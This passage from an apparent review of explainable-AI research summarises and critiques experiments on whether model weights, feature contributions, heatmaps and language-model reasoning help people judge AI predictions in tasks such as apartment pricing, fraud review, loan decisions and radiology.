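Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two reasons why seeing a model's weights could keep people from noticing its mistake. The extra numbers may have overloaded people, so they overlooked the strange layout. People may also have anchored on their own guesses of the model's prediction, which stayed on the screen in the first two experiments. People who could see two weights guessed the prediction well, so when the model overpriced an apartment, their guesses were too high as well. People who couldn't see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the layout, and guessed lower. If people did anchor on these guesses, understanding the model better would have made their final estimates worse.

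Anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect was still there in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed the prediction. Overload fits the third experiment, in which people had studied every apartment before they saw the weights. It also fits the poor results of people who saw eight weights, though they may instead have mistaken one of the weights for an error. The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to account for its overlap with the number of bedrooms and bathrooms.

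The warning is weaker evidence of overload than it seems. It would help people who had overlooked the layout, but also people who had noticed it and assumed that the formula accounted for it. It also lowered the estimates of people who couldn't see the weights and so couldn't have been distracted by them. If the amount of information were the problem, people who saw eight weights should also have missed more mistakes than people who saw only two, which are quick to read. Yet the number of features had no strong effect on how well people corrected the estimates for unusual apartments.

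The researchers did not collect evidence of what people looked at or thought, so they could not decide between these explanations. They recommend flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until somebody asks to see them. The experiments give some support to the first two recommendations, whether or not overload is the cause.

The effect of visible weights may also depend on the setting. The participants were laypeople who used a linear model and were paid a flat fee regardless of accuracy. A property valuer with money at stake might have examined the bathroom weight more critically.

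### Comprehension without more trust

Other researchers have measured understanding in more detail than by asking people to guess a number. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) had 199 people study a graduate admissions algorithm. This linear model used fifteen attributes of an applicant, such as test scores, to choose between strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept.

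A *white-box* display had a bar chart showing how an applicant's weighted attributes added up to the decision, with the boundaries between the four possible decisions marked. A *black-box* display left out the chart. Each display had a static version, where people browsed fixed profiles, and an interactive version, where they could change an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

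The white-box chart shows the model's calculation for one applicant at a time. In a linear model, the weighted attributes are also closely related to feature contributions, so the experiment does not test a model-level explanation on its own. People could still work out the general rule by comparing applicants.

Participants then answered twelve questions. They predicted the algorithm's decisions, chose which change would most improve an applicant's chances, and judged the effect of attributes whose names the researchers had hidden. Hiding the names kept people from relying on common sense, since almost anyone would guess that a higher grade helps.

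| Display | Average correct answers out of 12 |
|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 |

Cheng and colleagues estimate that showing the inner workings added about one correct answer. The averages above imply a smaller gain, about 0.8 with static displays and 0.6 with interactive ones. Their larger estimate seems to come from counting the control group among the people with a static black-box display. Letting people experiment with the inputs helped more than showing them the calculation, but took almost five minutes longer.

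People who saw the white-box chart scored higher but did not feel that they understood the algorithm better. The researchers suggest this was because the chart revealed how complicated the algorithm was. None of the displays changed how much people trusted the algorithm. Some participants wrote that a machine should not make the final decision at all, and others thought it would miss exceptional cases, objections that a clearer view of the weights would not address.

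The experiment shows that people can learn more about a model without becoming more willing to accept its output. It cannot show whether the algorithm deserved more trust, because participants made no admissions decisions and had no correct decisions to compare with the algorithm's.

### Reading more than the explanation contains

People can also come away from an accurate explanation with false beliefs. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four types of explanation of a model that predicted the risk of a disease:

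- the model itself, as a decision tree or the formula of a logistic regression
- global feature importance, as a bar chart
- a map of how the prediction for one patient changes with two features
- a *counterfactual*, meaning the smallest change to a patient's features that would change the prediction.

For each type of explanation, people judged one statement that they could check using the explanation and one that they could not. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". For example, an importance chart shows whether glucose matters most to the model, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars show the size of each feature's effect and not its direction.

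People judged the first kind of statement correctly 85 percent of the time with the map, 68 percent with the importance chart, 53 percent with the counterfactual and only 50 percent with the model itself. People could not necessarily use the formula or tree on the screen, even though it showed everything about how the model computes its predictions.

Participants did much worse at recognising what an explanation left out. They scored highest with the counterfactual, at 39 percent. Based on the researchers' statistical estimates, they scored about 27 percent with the model itself, 24 percent with the map and 20 percent with the importance chart. Guessing at random among the three answers would score about 33 percent, so people often drew a definite conclusion that the explanation did not support.

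The importance chart was easy to read, but people drew unsupported conclusions from it more often than from the counterfactual. With both the importance chart and the model itself, people who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who correctly answered that they could not tell. A loan officer might likewise read an importance chart and feel sure that a longer loan term raises the model's estimate of risk, when it actually lowers it.

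Each explanation needed its own questions, so some of the differences between the four types may come from the difficulty of the questions. Xuan and colleagues refined the wording in pilot studies to make the difficulty similar, but they asked only one question of each kind per explanation, which is a narrow test. The study measured only comprehension, so it cannot show how often such misreadings would make a decision worse.

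### How people reason from weights and rules

To learn where people go wrong, researchers have watched them use explanations and then built computer models of their reasoning. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting a neural network's output. The network classified wines by quality or mushrooms as edible or not, and the researchers disguised these labels as "Type 1" and "Type 2". The explanations came from a surrogate model, in the form of either a set of weights or a decision tree.

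Students who saw weights used two methods. Some multiplied values by their weights and added the results, usually roughly and only for the features that seemed to matter most. They got stuck when the total was so close to zero that a small error could change the answer. Others remembered which features pushed towards each type, looked at which values were high or low, and formed an overall impression without doing the arithmetic.

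With a decision tree, the students followed the branches from the top. This was easy while the tree was on the screen, but when the researchers hid it, students had to remember the questions and the thresholds. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72, and another could not recall which feature came next.

The researchers tested 340 people online, with the explanation visible in some trials and hidden in others. The surrogates agreed with the network in 90 percent of cases, so anyone who applied one perfectly would have scored 90 percent. People scored 74.8 percent for wine and 78.7 percent for mushrooms when they could see the tree, and 63.9 percent for both when they worked from memory. Guessing would give 50 percent.

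People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights visible. Neither weights nor trees were better overall. For wine, people with weights scored 72.3 percent from memory, clearly more than people with trees. For mushrooms, people with visible weights scored 65.6 percent, compared with 78.7 percent for people with visible trees. The researchers attribute this partly to the mushroom features, which combined in ways that a weighted sum captures poorly.

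People found it harder to change one feature so that the network's prediction would change. For wine, they managed this in 43.6 percent of trials with weights and 26.8 percent with trees. Being able to predict a model's output is therefore different from knowing how to change it, which a rejected loan applicant might want to know.

To explain these scores, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a program called CoXAM that imitates a person using the display. It stores weights or branches in a memory that can fail, makes noisy judgements, and chooses the method that best balances accuracy and time. Its accuracy in predicting the network's output was typically within two percentage points of people's.

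In CoXAM's simulations of the wine task, rough arithmetic with the weights was right 48.1 percent of the time, while the overall impression was right 73.3 percent of the time. The wine features had large values, which are hard to multiply and add mentally. For mushrooms, where the numbers were smaller, the arithmetic worked better than the impression. When the task was to change the prediction, CoXAM estimated that in about 43 percent of trials, people given decision trees repeated a change they had made before. Repeating a change is quick, but one that alters the prediction for one wine may not alter it for another.

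These estimates of how often people used each method are inferred from their answers, and the program can fit the answers well without matching what every person was thinking. The results may also overstate how well the general public would do, because the researchers excluded 300 other people who failed questions about how to read the display.

In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), the same researchers studied explanations of single cases. They asked 335 people to predict a model's output using a bar for each of five features. Some people saw signed contributions, where each bar pointed towards one answer or the other. Others saw unsigned importance scores, which showed the size of each feature's effect but not its direction.

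In the preliminary interviews, everyone who saw signed bars added them up, at least roughly. This predicts the output well but requires little understanding of the model, because the sum more or less reveals the output. With unsigned bars, people had to work out the directions from earlier cases. Some looked for patterns in the lengths of the bars and ignored the features' values, and others gave up on the bars. In the main study, between 22 and 35 percent of test sessions with unsigned bars best matched a strategy that did not use the explanation.

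### Showing people a language model's reasoning

The reasoning that a language model writes before its answer is easier to read than a set of weights because it is in words. But it may leave out what produced the answer, as the tests with planted hints showed. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

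The participants were high school graduates who judged answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that outputs its full reasoning. The researchers chose four correct and four incorrect answers for each person and paid a bonus for every accurate judgement.

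Each of five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. The paper reports overall accuracy and how often people accepted correct answers, which together imply how often they accepted wrong ones.

| Shown with the question | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
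|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps. The results for one-sided arguments partly support this, since people accepted more wrong answers as well as more correct ones. But the full reasoning did better than the conclusion suggests. It raised acceptance of correct answers by fifteen points and of wrong answers by only two, and people who saw it were as accurate overall as people who saw the two-sided explanation.

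People who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers, while people who saw arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong ones. Arguments on both sides would be preferable wherever acting on a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

Each group made only about 200 judgements, too few to settle the matter. A difference of less than about ten points in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance, and accuracy rose only from 54 to 60 percent with either display. Chance could also easily explain all the differences in how often people accepted wrong answers compared with seeing the answer alone.

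Summaries matter most in practice, because several leading developers show users a summary instead of the full reasoning. Summaries improved accuracy by only about two points. Participants also rated the full reasoning and its summary as the least helpful explanations of how the model reached its answer, although both appear to describe exactly that.

Explanations also increased overreliance in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers varied whether a language model's answer to a factual question was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it linked to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

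These explanations were part of the answer, not a record of the model's reasoning, but the results suggest when written reasoning might help. A contradiction gives readers a reason to doubt an answer even if they know nothing about the subject, and a source lets them check the answer.

### From understanding a model to deciding better

To correct the model's mistake in the apartment experiments, a person had to notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, know that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, realise that a third bathroom is worth much less in such a small home, and decide how much to subtract. Seeing the model's weights gave people only the $350,000 figure. The warning drew attention to the layout, and people who received it made similar corrections whether or not they could see the weights, so not knowing the formula does not seem to have been their main obstacle.

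Someone can get a perfect score on a simulation test by predicting all of a model's outputs, including its mistakes, without being able to tell which outputs are wrong. Recognising a wrong output takes the knowledge of the task that Chen, Feng and colleagues' proof requires.

The weights were useful to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves, who saw that the model put too much value on extra bathrooms and so chose and invented apartments that it would overprice. They were looking for weaknesses and had time to think about what each weight implied, while their participants had a dozen apartments to price. An experienced valuer might make the same inferences while pricing a single apartment, but these experiments did not test experts.

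## Experiments that add feature contributions to a prediction

The test of feature contributions, as with model-level explanations, is whether people make better decisions with them than with the AI's prediction alone. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments from 27 publications and compared explained predictions with predictions alone and with no AI.

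The results are in *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

g = (average with explanations − average without) / s × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

Here *s* is the standard deviation of people's scores within the groups, and *N* is the total number of people in both groups. The last factor slightly reduces the estimate for small samples. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, a *g* of 0.52 means a difference of about six points in decision accuracy, and a *g* of 0.09 means about one point.

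| Comparison | g | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained predictions against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained predictions against AI-only support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only feature contributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, only similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, only counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

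The first comparison covers about 4,600 people and the second about 7,700. People who saw a prediction with an explanation clearly did better than people who had no AI help, but most of that advantage seems to come from the prediction itself.

Even the small remaining effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on problems such as unclear randomisation or excluding participants afterwards. The four studies at high risk had an average effect of 0.28, compared with 0.05 for those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The interval for the low-risk studies includes both zero and the overall average of 0.09, so they don't prove that explanations are useless.

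Feature contributions had the largest effect of the three types of explanation, but the differences between the types were not significant. Haag's feature-contribution category also includes accounts of how a model works, so the figure of 0.11 cannot show whether those accounts help more or less than contributions do. The analysis covers only decisions with two possible answers and leaves out simulation tasks.

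A few unusual results account for most of the disagreement between the studies. When Haag removed five of the 68 comparisons with AI-only support, the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50 to 15 percent, while the average effect barely changed. Explanations usually add little, but in some settings they seem to help or harm much more.

### Incomes and reoffending

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) reported a typical result in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They recruited 300 people on Mechanical Turk. Half judged whether people in American census data had high incomes, and the other half whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each task, 50 people worked without AI, 50 saw an AI's prediction and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether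 they had been right.

When predicting incomes, where the AI was right about 84 percent of the time, both groups with AI did better than the group without it. The two AI groups did not differ significantly. When predicting reoffending, all three groups were about equally accurate. People without AI were right 63.7 percent of the time and the AI only about 69 percent, so its predictions could not have helped much.

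Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and the explanations did not make them better at telling when it was right. Only 14 of the 200 participants who had the AI's help were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanations.

The explanations in this experiment were *anchors*, rules based on a few features that almost always settle the model's prediction, whatever the values of the other features. For example, a rule might be that the model predicts a high income for anyone with a degree who works more than 50 hours a week. An anchor identifies features that counted but not how much each one counted, so it is related to feature contributions but not the same. Haag groups anchors with counterfactuals.

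The experiment was also too small to detect the average effect in Haag's analysis. Alufaisan and colleagues planned it to detect a medium-sized effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, they would have needed nearly 2,000 people in each group. So even if a single experiment of the usual size finds no benefit, there could still be a gain of one percentage point, which might matter to a bank that makes a million decisions a year.

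### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

Laypeople may lack the knowledge to use an explanation, so it is also important to test explanations with professionals. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied three analysts who review suspicious purchases for a large online retailer. The retailer's model gives every purchase a risk score. Software approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high scores, and the analysts review those in between.

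Sérgio Jesus and colleagues had already run an experiment in this setting. The model's score made analysts faster but much less accurate than they were with the purchase data alone, and explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. But the researchers had altered the sample so that half of the purchases were fraudulent, allowed analysts only to accept or reject each purchase, and counted every error equally.

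Amarasinghe and colleagues made the task more realistic. They kept the true 15 percent fraud rate among reviewed purchases and let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They also measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. This measure reflects the value of each purchase and the fact that missing a fraud usually costs the retailer more than blocking a genuine customer.

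The analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each of seven conditions. Three conditions added feature contributions from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Two more showed fake explanations that listed features chosen at random or irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| Shown to analysts | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Share of frauds caught |
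|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

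The score saved the analysts almost half a minute per purchase and made them more accurate. None of the real explanations did better than the fake ones or significantly improved any measure of the analysts' decisions, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower.

The table also shows why accuracy is a poor measure for this job. Analysts were most accurate with LIME, but they lost the most revenue with it. Approving every purchase would have been 85 percent accurate, higher than any condition in the table.

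Analysts caught fewer frauds with explanations than with the score alone, but this could be chance because each condition contained only about 75 frauds. They still felt better informed with LIME's explanations, saying they were sure of 36 percent of their decisions, compared with 24 percent when they saw only the score. The fake explanations did not raise their confidence, so the analysts could apparently tell that those were poor, but this made no difference to their results.

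The experiment had only three analysts, who went through the conditions in sequence. Of the explanations, they saw SHAP first and the fake ones last, by which time they may have learned to ignore the explanations. The researchers also changed several parts of the earlier experiment at once, so we can't tell from the two results which change removed the benefit. One possibility they raise is that analysts who are used to seeing little fraud judge badly when half of the purchases are fraudulent.

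### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

Explanations helped much more in two experiments on visual inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each worker checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects such as a missing component, with a picture of a faultless board for comparison. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers saw only the score, and the others also saw a *heatmap*, which coloured the parts of the picture where the AI detected a possible defect.

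Only 28 of the 200 boards were defective, so the researchers used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faultless boards that a worker approved and the share of defective boards that the worker rejected. A worker who approved every board would score 50 percent. The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion.

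| Result | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones, without taking longer. Nearly three-quarters of them did better than the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 percent.

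The radiologists, by contrast, improved because they raised fewer false alarms with heatmaps. They found no more lesions. The published averages imply that they wrongly reported a lesion in about 23 percent of healthy X-rays, down from about 32 percent. They did this by agreeing with the AI more often, including when it was wrong, so their overreliance rose along with their balanced accuracy. They accepted about 49 percent of the AI's errors, up from about 42 percent.

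The figures for wrong predictions depend on few pictures. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Many people judged each of those pictures, but five different errors might have been easier or harder to spot.

The heatmaps also helped partly because people otherwise relied on the AI too little. The researchers did not tell anyone how accurate it was, and workers who saw only the score did considerably worse than the AI. Telling them its accuracy might have persuaded them to follow it more even without heatmaps, but it would not have helped them find its mistakes.

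### Why explanations helped in one place and not the other

Expertise does not explain the difference well. The professional fraud analysts gained nothing from the explanations. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people from Mechanical Turk, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the 7.7 points experienced workers gained.

The results fit better with how easily people could check the answer, which is consistent with Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they allow verification. When a heatmap highlights one corner of a circuit board, a worker can compare that corner with the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist can look at a highlighted patch of lung but may still be unsure whether the shadow there is a lesion. When the explanation shows a contribution from the delivery address, the fraud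 analyst can already see that address on the screen, and looking at it again does not reveal whether somebody stole the card.

The tasks differed in other ways too. The fraud analysts saw only purchases the model was uncertain about, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the reasons behind such middling scores may be less clear. The factory heatmap gave more than a list of contributions, because it marked where a board differed from a faultless one, which is close to marking the defect itself. No one has compared these tasks while varying only how easily people could check the answer, so this account remains a plausible reading of separate experiments.

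Another experiment suggests that what an explanation points to matters more than whether it describes the model. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) summarises work on matching papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers. As a stand-in for that job, participants matched a short summary to the right article using a model's scores. Some also saw highlights from popular explanation methods such as SHAP. Most of them found the highlights helpful, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the scores.

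In one example, SHAP did not clearly highlight a passage about rising river levels, the only detail that distinguished the right article from the others. The researchers then highlighted the passages that most resembled the summary. People with these highlights did better than people with scores alone, even though the highlights explained nothing about the model. The highlights showed readers where to find evidence for the answer, as the heatmaps did for the factory workers.

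### Explanations that make people agree

Adding explanations, or a friendlier way to ask for them, does not solve this problem. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone. They then saw advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and could change their answer.

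One group received only the advice. A second could open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation:

- SHAP contributions for the applicant
- partial dependence curves for the model as a whole
- a counterfactual for the applicant
- a tool for trying out other values
- the path through a decision tree that led to the prediction.

Three more groups got the same explanations through a chat. The first group chose from scripted questions. The second group did too, but the script also steered them towards the features they had named as reasons for their own decision. The third group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

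| Shown with the advice | Accuracy | Switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right | Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat about their own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Every kind of explanation made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. With GPT-4, they kept a correct answer only 11 percent of the time, significantly less often than with the dashboard. Explanations also seem to have led people to correct more of their own mistakes, but this effect was significant only for the ordinary scripted chat. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

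He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people feel they understand something far better than they do. People who reported more understanding and trust tended to rely too much on the AI. Those who chatted with GPT-4 were also worse than the other groups given explanations at identifying the features that mattered most to the model. Both findings fit the illusion, but the researchers did not manipulate people's sense of understanding to test whether it caused the overreliance.

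Everyone outside the first group could see both the feature contributions for one applicant and accounts of the whole model, so the experiment cannot show which of them was responsible. Newer language models may explain a prediction more accurately than GPT-4 did, or may just be more convincing when the prediction is wrong.

### Knowing when to hand over a case

In these experiments, people saw the AI's answer before choosing their own. An officer might instead have to decide which applications to leave to the AI before seeing its predictions. That choice depends partly on how well people know their own limits. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations improve this self-knowledge.

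In their first experiment, 149 German estate agents priced four apartments for listing. For each one, they could submit their own estimate or delegate the task to an AI. Before they started, half of the agents saw curves showing how each feature, such as living space or year of construction, affected the AI's predictions in general. The researchers built these curves from SHAP values and added three worked examples. This was a global explanation based on feature contributions, because the agents saw no contributions for the apartments they had to price.

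The agents were badly overconfident. Without the curves, they expected to come within 10 percent of the true listing price 54 percent of the time but did so 11 percent of the time. Those who saw the curves expected to do so 44 percent of the time and did so 14 percent of the time. Their estimates were not significantly better, but their confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. They also delegated 54 percent of the apartments, compared with 41 percent for agents without the curves.

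Their average error, counting the AI's estimates for delegated apartments, fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. More delegation explains only part of this. If the agents without curves had delegated 54 percent of their apartments and otherwise made the same average errors, the overall average would have fallen only to about €290,000. The rest of the improvement suggests that agents who saw the curves were better at choosing which apartments to price themselves.

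The curves might instead have taught the agents how to value apartments. To check this, the researchers had the agents make one of the four delegation decisions before they saw anything about the apartment. Without that information, the agents could not judge better which apartments to keep, but better pricing skills would still have helped them value the ones they kept. Agents who had seen the curves did no better on those apartments, so they probably had not learned to price apartments.

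The second experiment repeated the test with 200 finance and insurance workers, who predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 LendingClub loans. The curves reduced overconfidence from 11.8 to 4.2 points, raised delegation from 53.5 to 59.1 percent and improved accuracy from 63.2 to 66.0 percent. Confidence fell by 6.5 points for loans that people in an earlier test had found hard and by 3.6 points for easier ones, so people became somewhat better at telling which loans they were likely to misjudge.

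The effects appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from the participant's own. An officer who gives little weight to whether an applicant is a new customer may start to doubt her judgement of new customers when she learns that the AI gives it a lot. That doubt is useful only if the AI has found a real pattern. Von Zahn and colleagues point out that explaining a model that had learned a spurious pattern could lower people's confidence for no good reason.

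The estate agents would have done even better by delegating everything to the AI, since its average error was about €114,000. Lower confidence was bound to help them somewhat, because it encouraged them to use a system much better than they were. With a weaker AI, the same loss of confidence could make decisions worse.

### Whether people learn if they were right

People can also discover an AI's weaknesses by seeing how its predictions turn out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this makes explanations more useful. It reanalyses data from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which covers 74 studies and 370 measured effects.

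For that data set, Vaccaro and colleagues used a tougher standard than Haag's. They compared people who had AI support with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better, and called any advantage *synergy*. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time, and people score 80 percent with its predictions and 85 percent when those predictions are explained. The explanations add five points, but synergy is still negative because the AI alone does better. On average, Vaccaro and colleagues found negative synergy, with or without explanations.

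Berger and colleagues divided the results by whether participants received *outcome feedback*, meaning they learned the correct answer after each case. Synergy was clearly negative in studies with explanations but no feedback (*g* = −0.31). In studies with both, *g* was 0.30. The estimated difference was 0.60, with a 97 percent probability of being positive. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

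One reason could be that people can learn from an explanation when they also see the outcome. If a loan officer sees that the AI relied heavily on last year's income and then learns that the borrower defaulted, she can start to notice when that feature leads to wrong predictions. Without the outcome, the same explanation can make every prediction seem equally reasonable.

The evidence for this is still limited. Only 24 of the 370 effects came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and the 95 percent interval for their synergy runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so it may not be positive. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as how hard the task was. Berger and colleagues found effects in the same direction when they accounted for other recorded characteristics of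 the studies one at a time, but this cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded.

Alufaisan and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every case, but explanations still did not significantly improve their decisions. A session of 50 cases may be too short for people to learn when a model fails, especially if it makes only eight or nine mistakes, as the income model did on average.

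Most experiments offer even less chance to learn. The typical study in the data set had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. In interviews after the fraud experiment, the analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the lack of feedback was an important difference from their real job, where they regularly hear how they are doing and which cases they got wrong.

Loan officers would wait much longer for such feedback, because a borrower may take years to repay or default. A bank could instead train its officers on old loans with known outcomes, showing the prediction and explanation first and the result immediately afterwards.

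## Experiments that compare the two kinds of explanation

The experiments described so far tested model-level explanations and feature contributions separately, on different tasks and with different people. Seeing a model's weights did not help people price apartments, and Haag's pooled estimate of the effect of feature contributions was about a tenth of a standard deviation. Comparing these results would not show which kind of explanation works better. That requires showing people the same predictions and varying only the explanation. A handful of experiments come close to this.

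### Loan and job applications

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, compared the two kinds of explanation using data from two of their earlier experiments, in which people accepted or rejected loan or job applications with advice from an AI. They report 242 participants, 146 from the loan experiment and 96 from the hiring one. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and a score for its *confidence*, meaning how certain the prediction was. In each experiment, one group also saw feature contributions for the application, and another saw what the paper calls a model-centric explanation, such as a set of rules.

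The main analysis covers 1,066 decisions in which the AI was right. It models the odds of a correct decision, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log(odds) = −0.03 + 1.04 × (high confidence) + 0.38 × (contributions) + 0.06 × (high confidence and contributions)

Each term in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if not. Feature contributions multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.46, with a *p*-value of .030, meaning that a difference this large would arise about 3 percent of the time if the type of explanation made no difference. High confidence mattered more, multiplying the odds by 2.83. Converted into percentages, the formula gives these rates of correct decisions:

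| AI's stated confidence | Model-centric explanation | Feature contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

The paper puts the gain from contributions at about 6 percent, but its formula implies eight or nine percentage points.

The AI was right in all of these cases, so deciding correctly meant agreeing with it. The result shows that people given feature contributions agreed more often with correct advice. They would have decided better overall only if they did not also agree more often with incorrect advice, and the paper reports no result for mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

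The effect of confidence is also hard to interpret. The AI calculated the confidence scores, so the applications with high scores may have been clearer cases. In the loan experiment, only two of the correct predictions had high confidence and only three had low confidence. To measure the effect of the score itself, researchers would have to show different scores for the same application.

### People who enjoy effortful thinking

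Cau and Spano also looked at *need for cognition*, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They divided participants into a low and a high group based on how well participants said six statements described them. The analysis covers 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

When people saw feature contributions instead of a model-centric explanation, those with a low need for cognition copied the AI's mistake less often, and those with a high need for cognition copied it more often. The difference between these effects was only just significant (*p* = .041). Cau and Spano suggest that concrete details discourage less analytical people from copying blindly, and that analytical people study the details and persuade themselves to accept a wrong prediction.

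The percentages in the text do not follow from the coefficients in the paper's own table.

| Need for cognition | Explanation | Mistakes copied, as stated | Mistakes copied, from the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model-centric | 28% | 81% |
| Low | Contributions | 11% | 62% |
| High | Model-centric | 17% | 67% |
| High | Contributions | 24% | 80% |

The last column and the stated figures show differences in the same directions, but their levels are far apart. The table of coefficients labels its baseline "hiring", so it may leave out a term for the loan task. Adding a term of about −2.4 would change the last column to 28, 13, 16 and 27 percent, close to the stated figures. But the published results leave unclear whether people copied the mistakes the AI made when it was uncertain about a fifth or nearly three-quarters of the time.

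The evidence for each group separately is weaker still. The reduction among people with a low need for cognition was not significant (*p* = .10), and the paper reports no separate test of the increase among the others. Half of the result depends on a single application, because each participant in the loan experiment saw only one wrong prediction with low confidence. Cau and Spano propose that designers might emphasise contributions for one type of person and withhold them from the other when the AI is unsure, but 133 decisions are little evidence for designing systems this way.

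### What the two experiments had shown people

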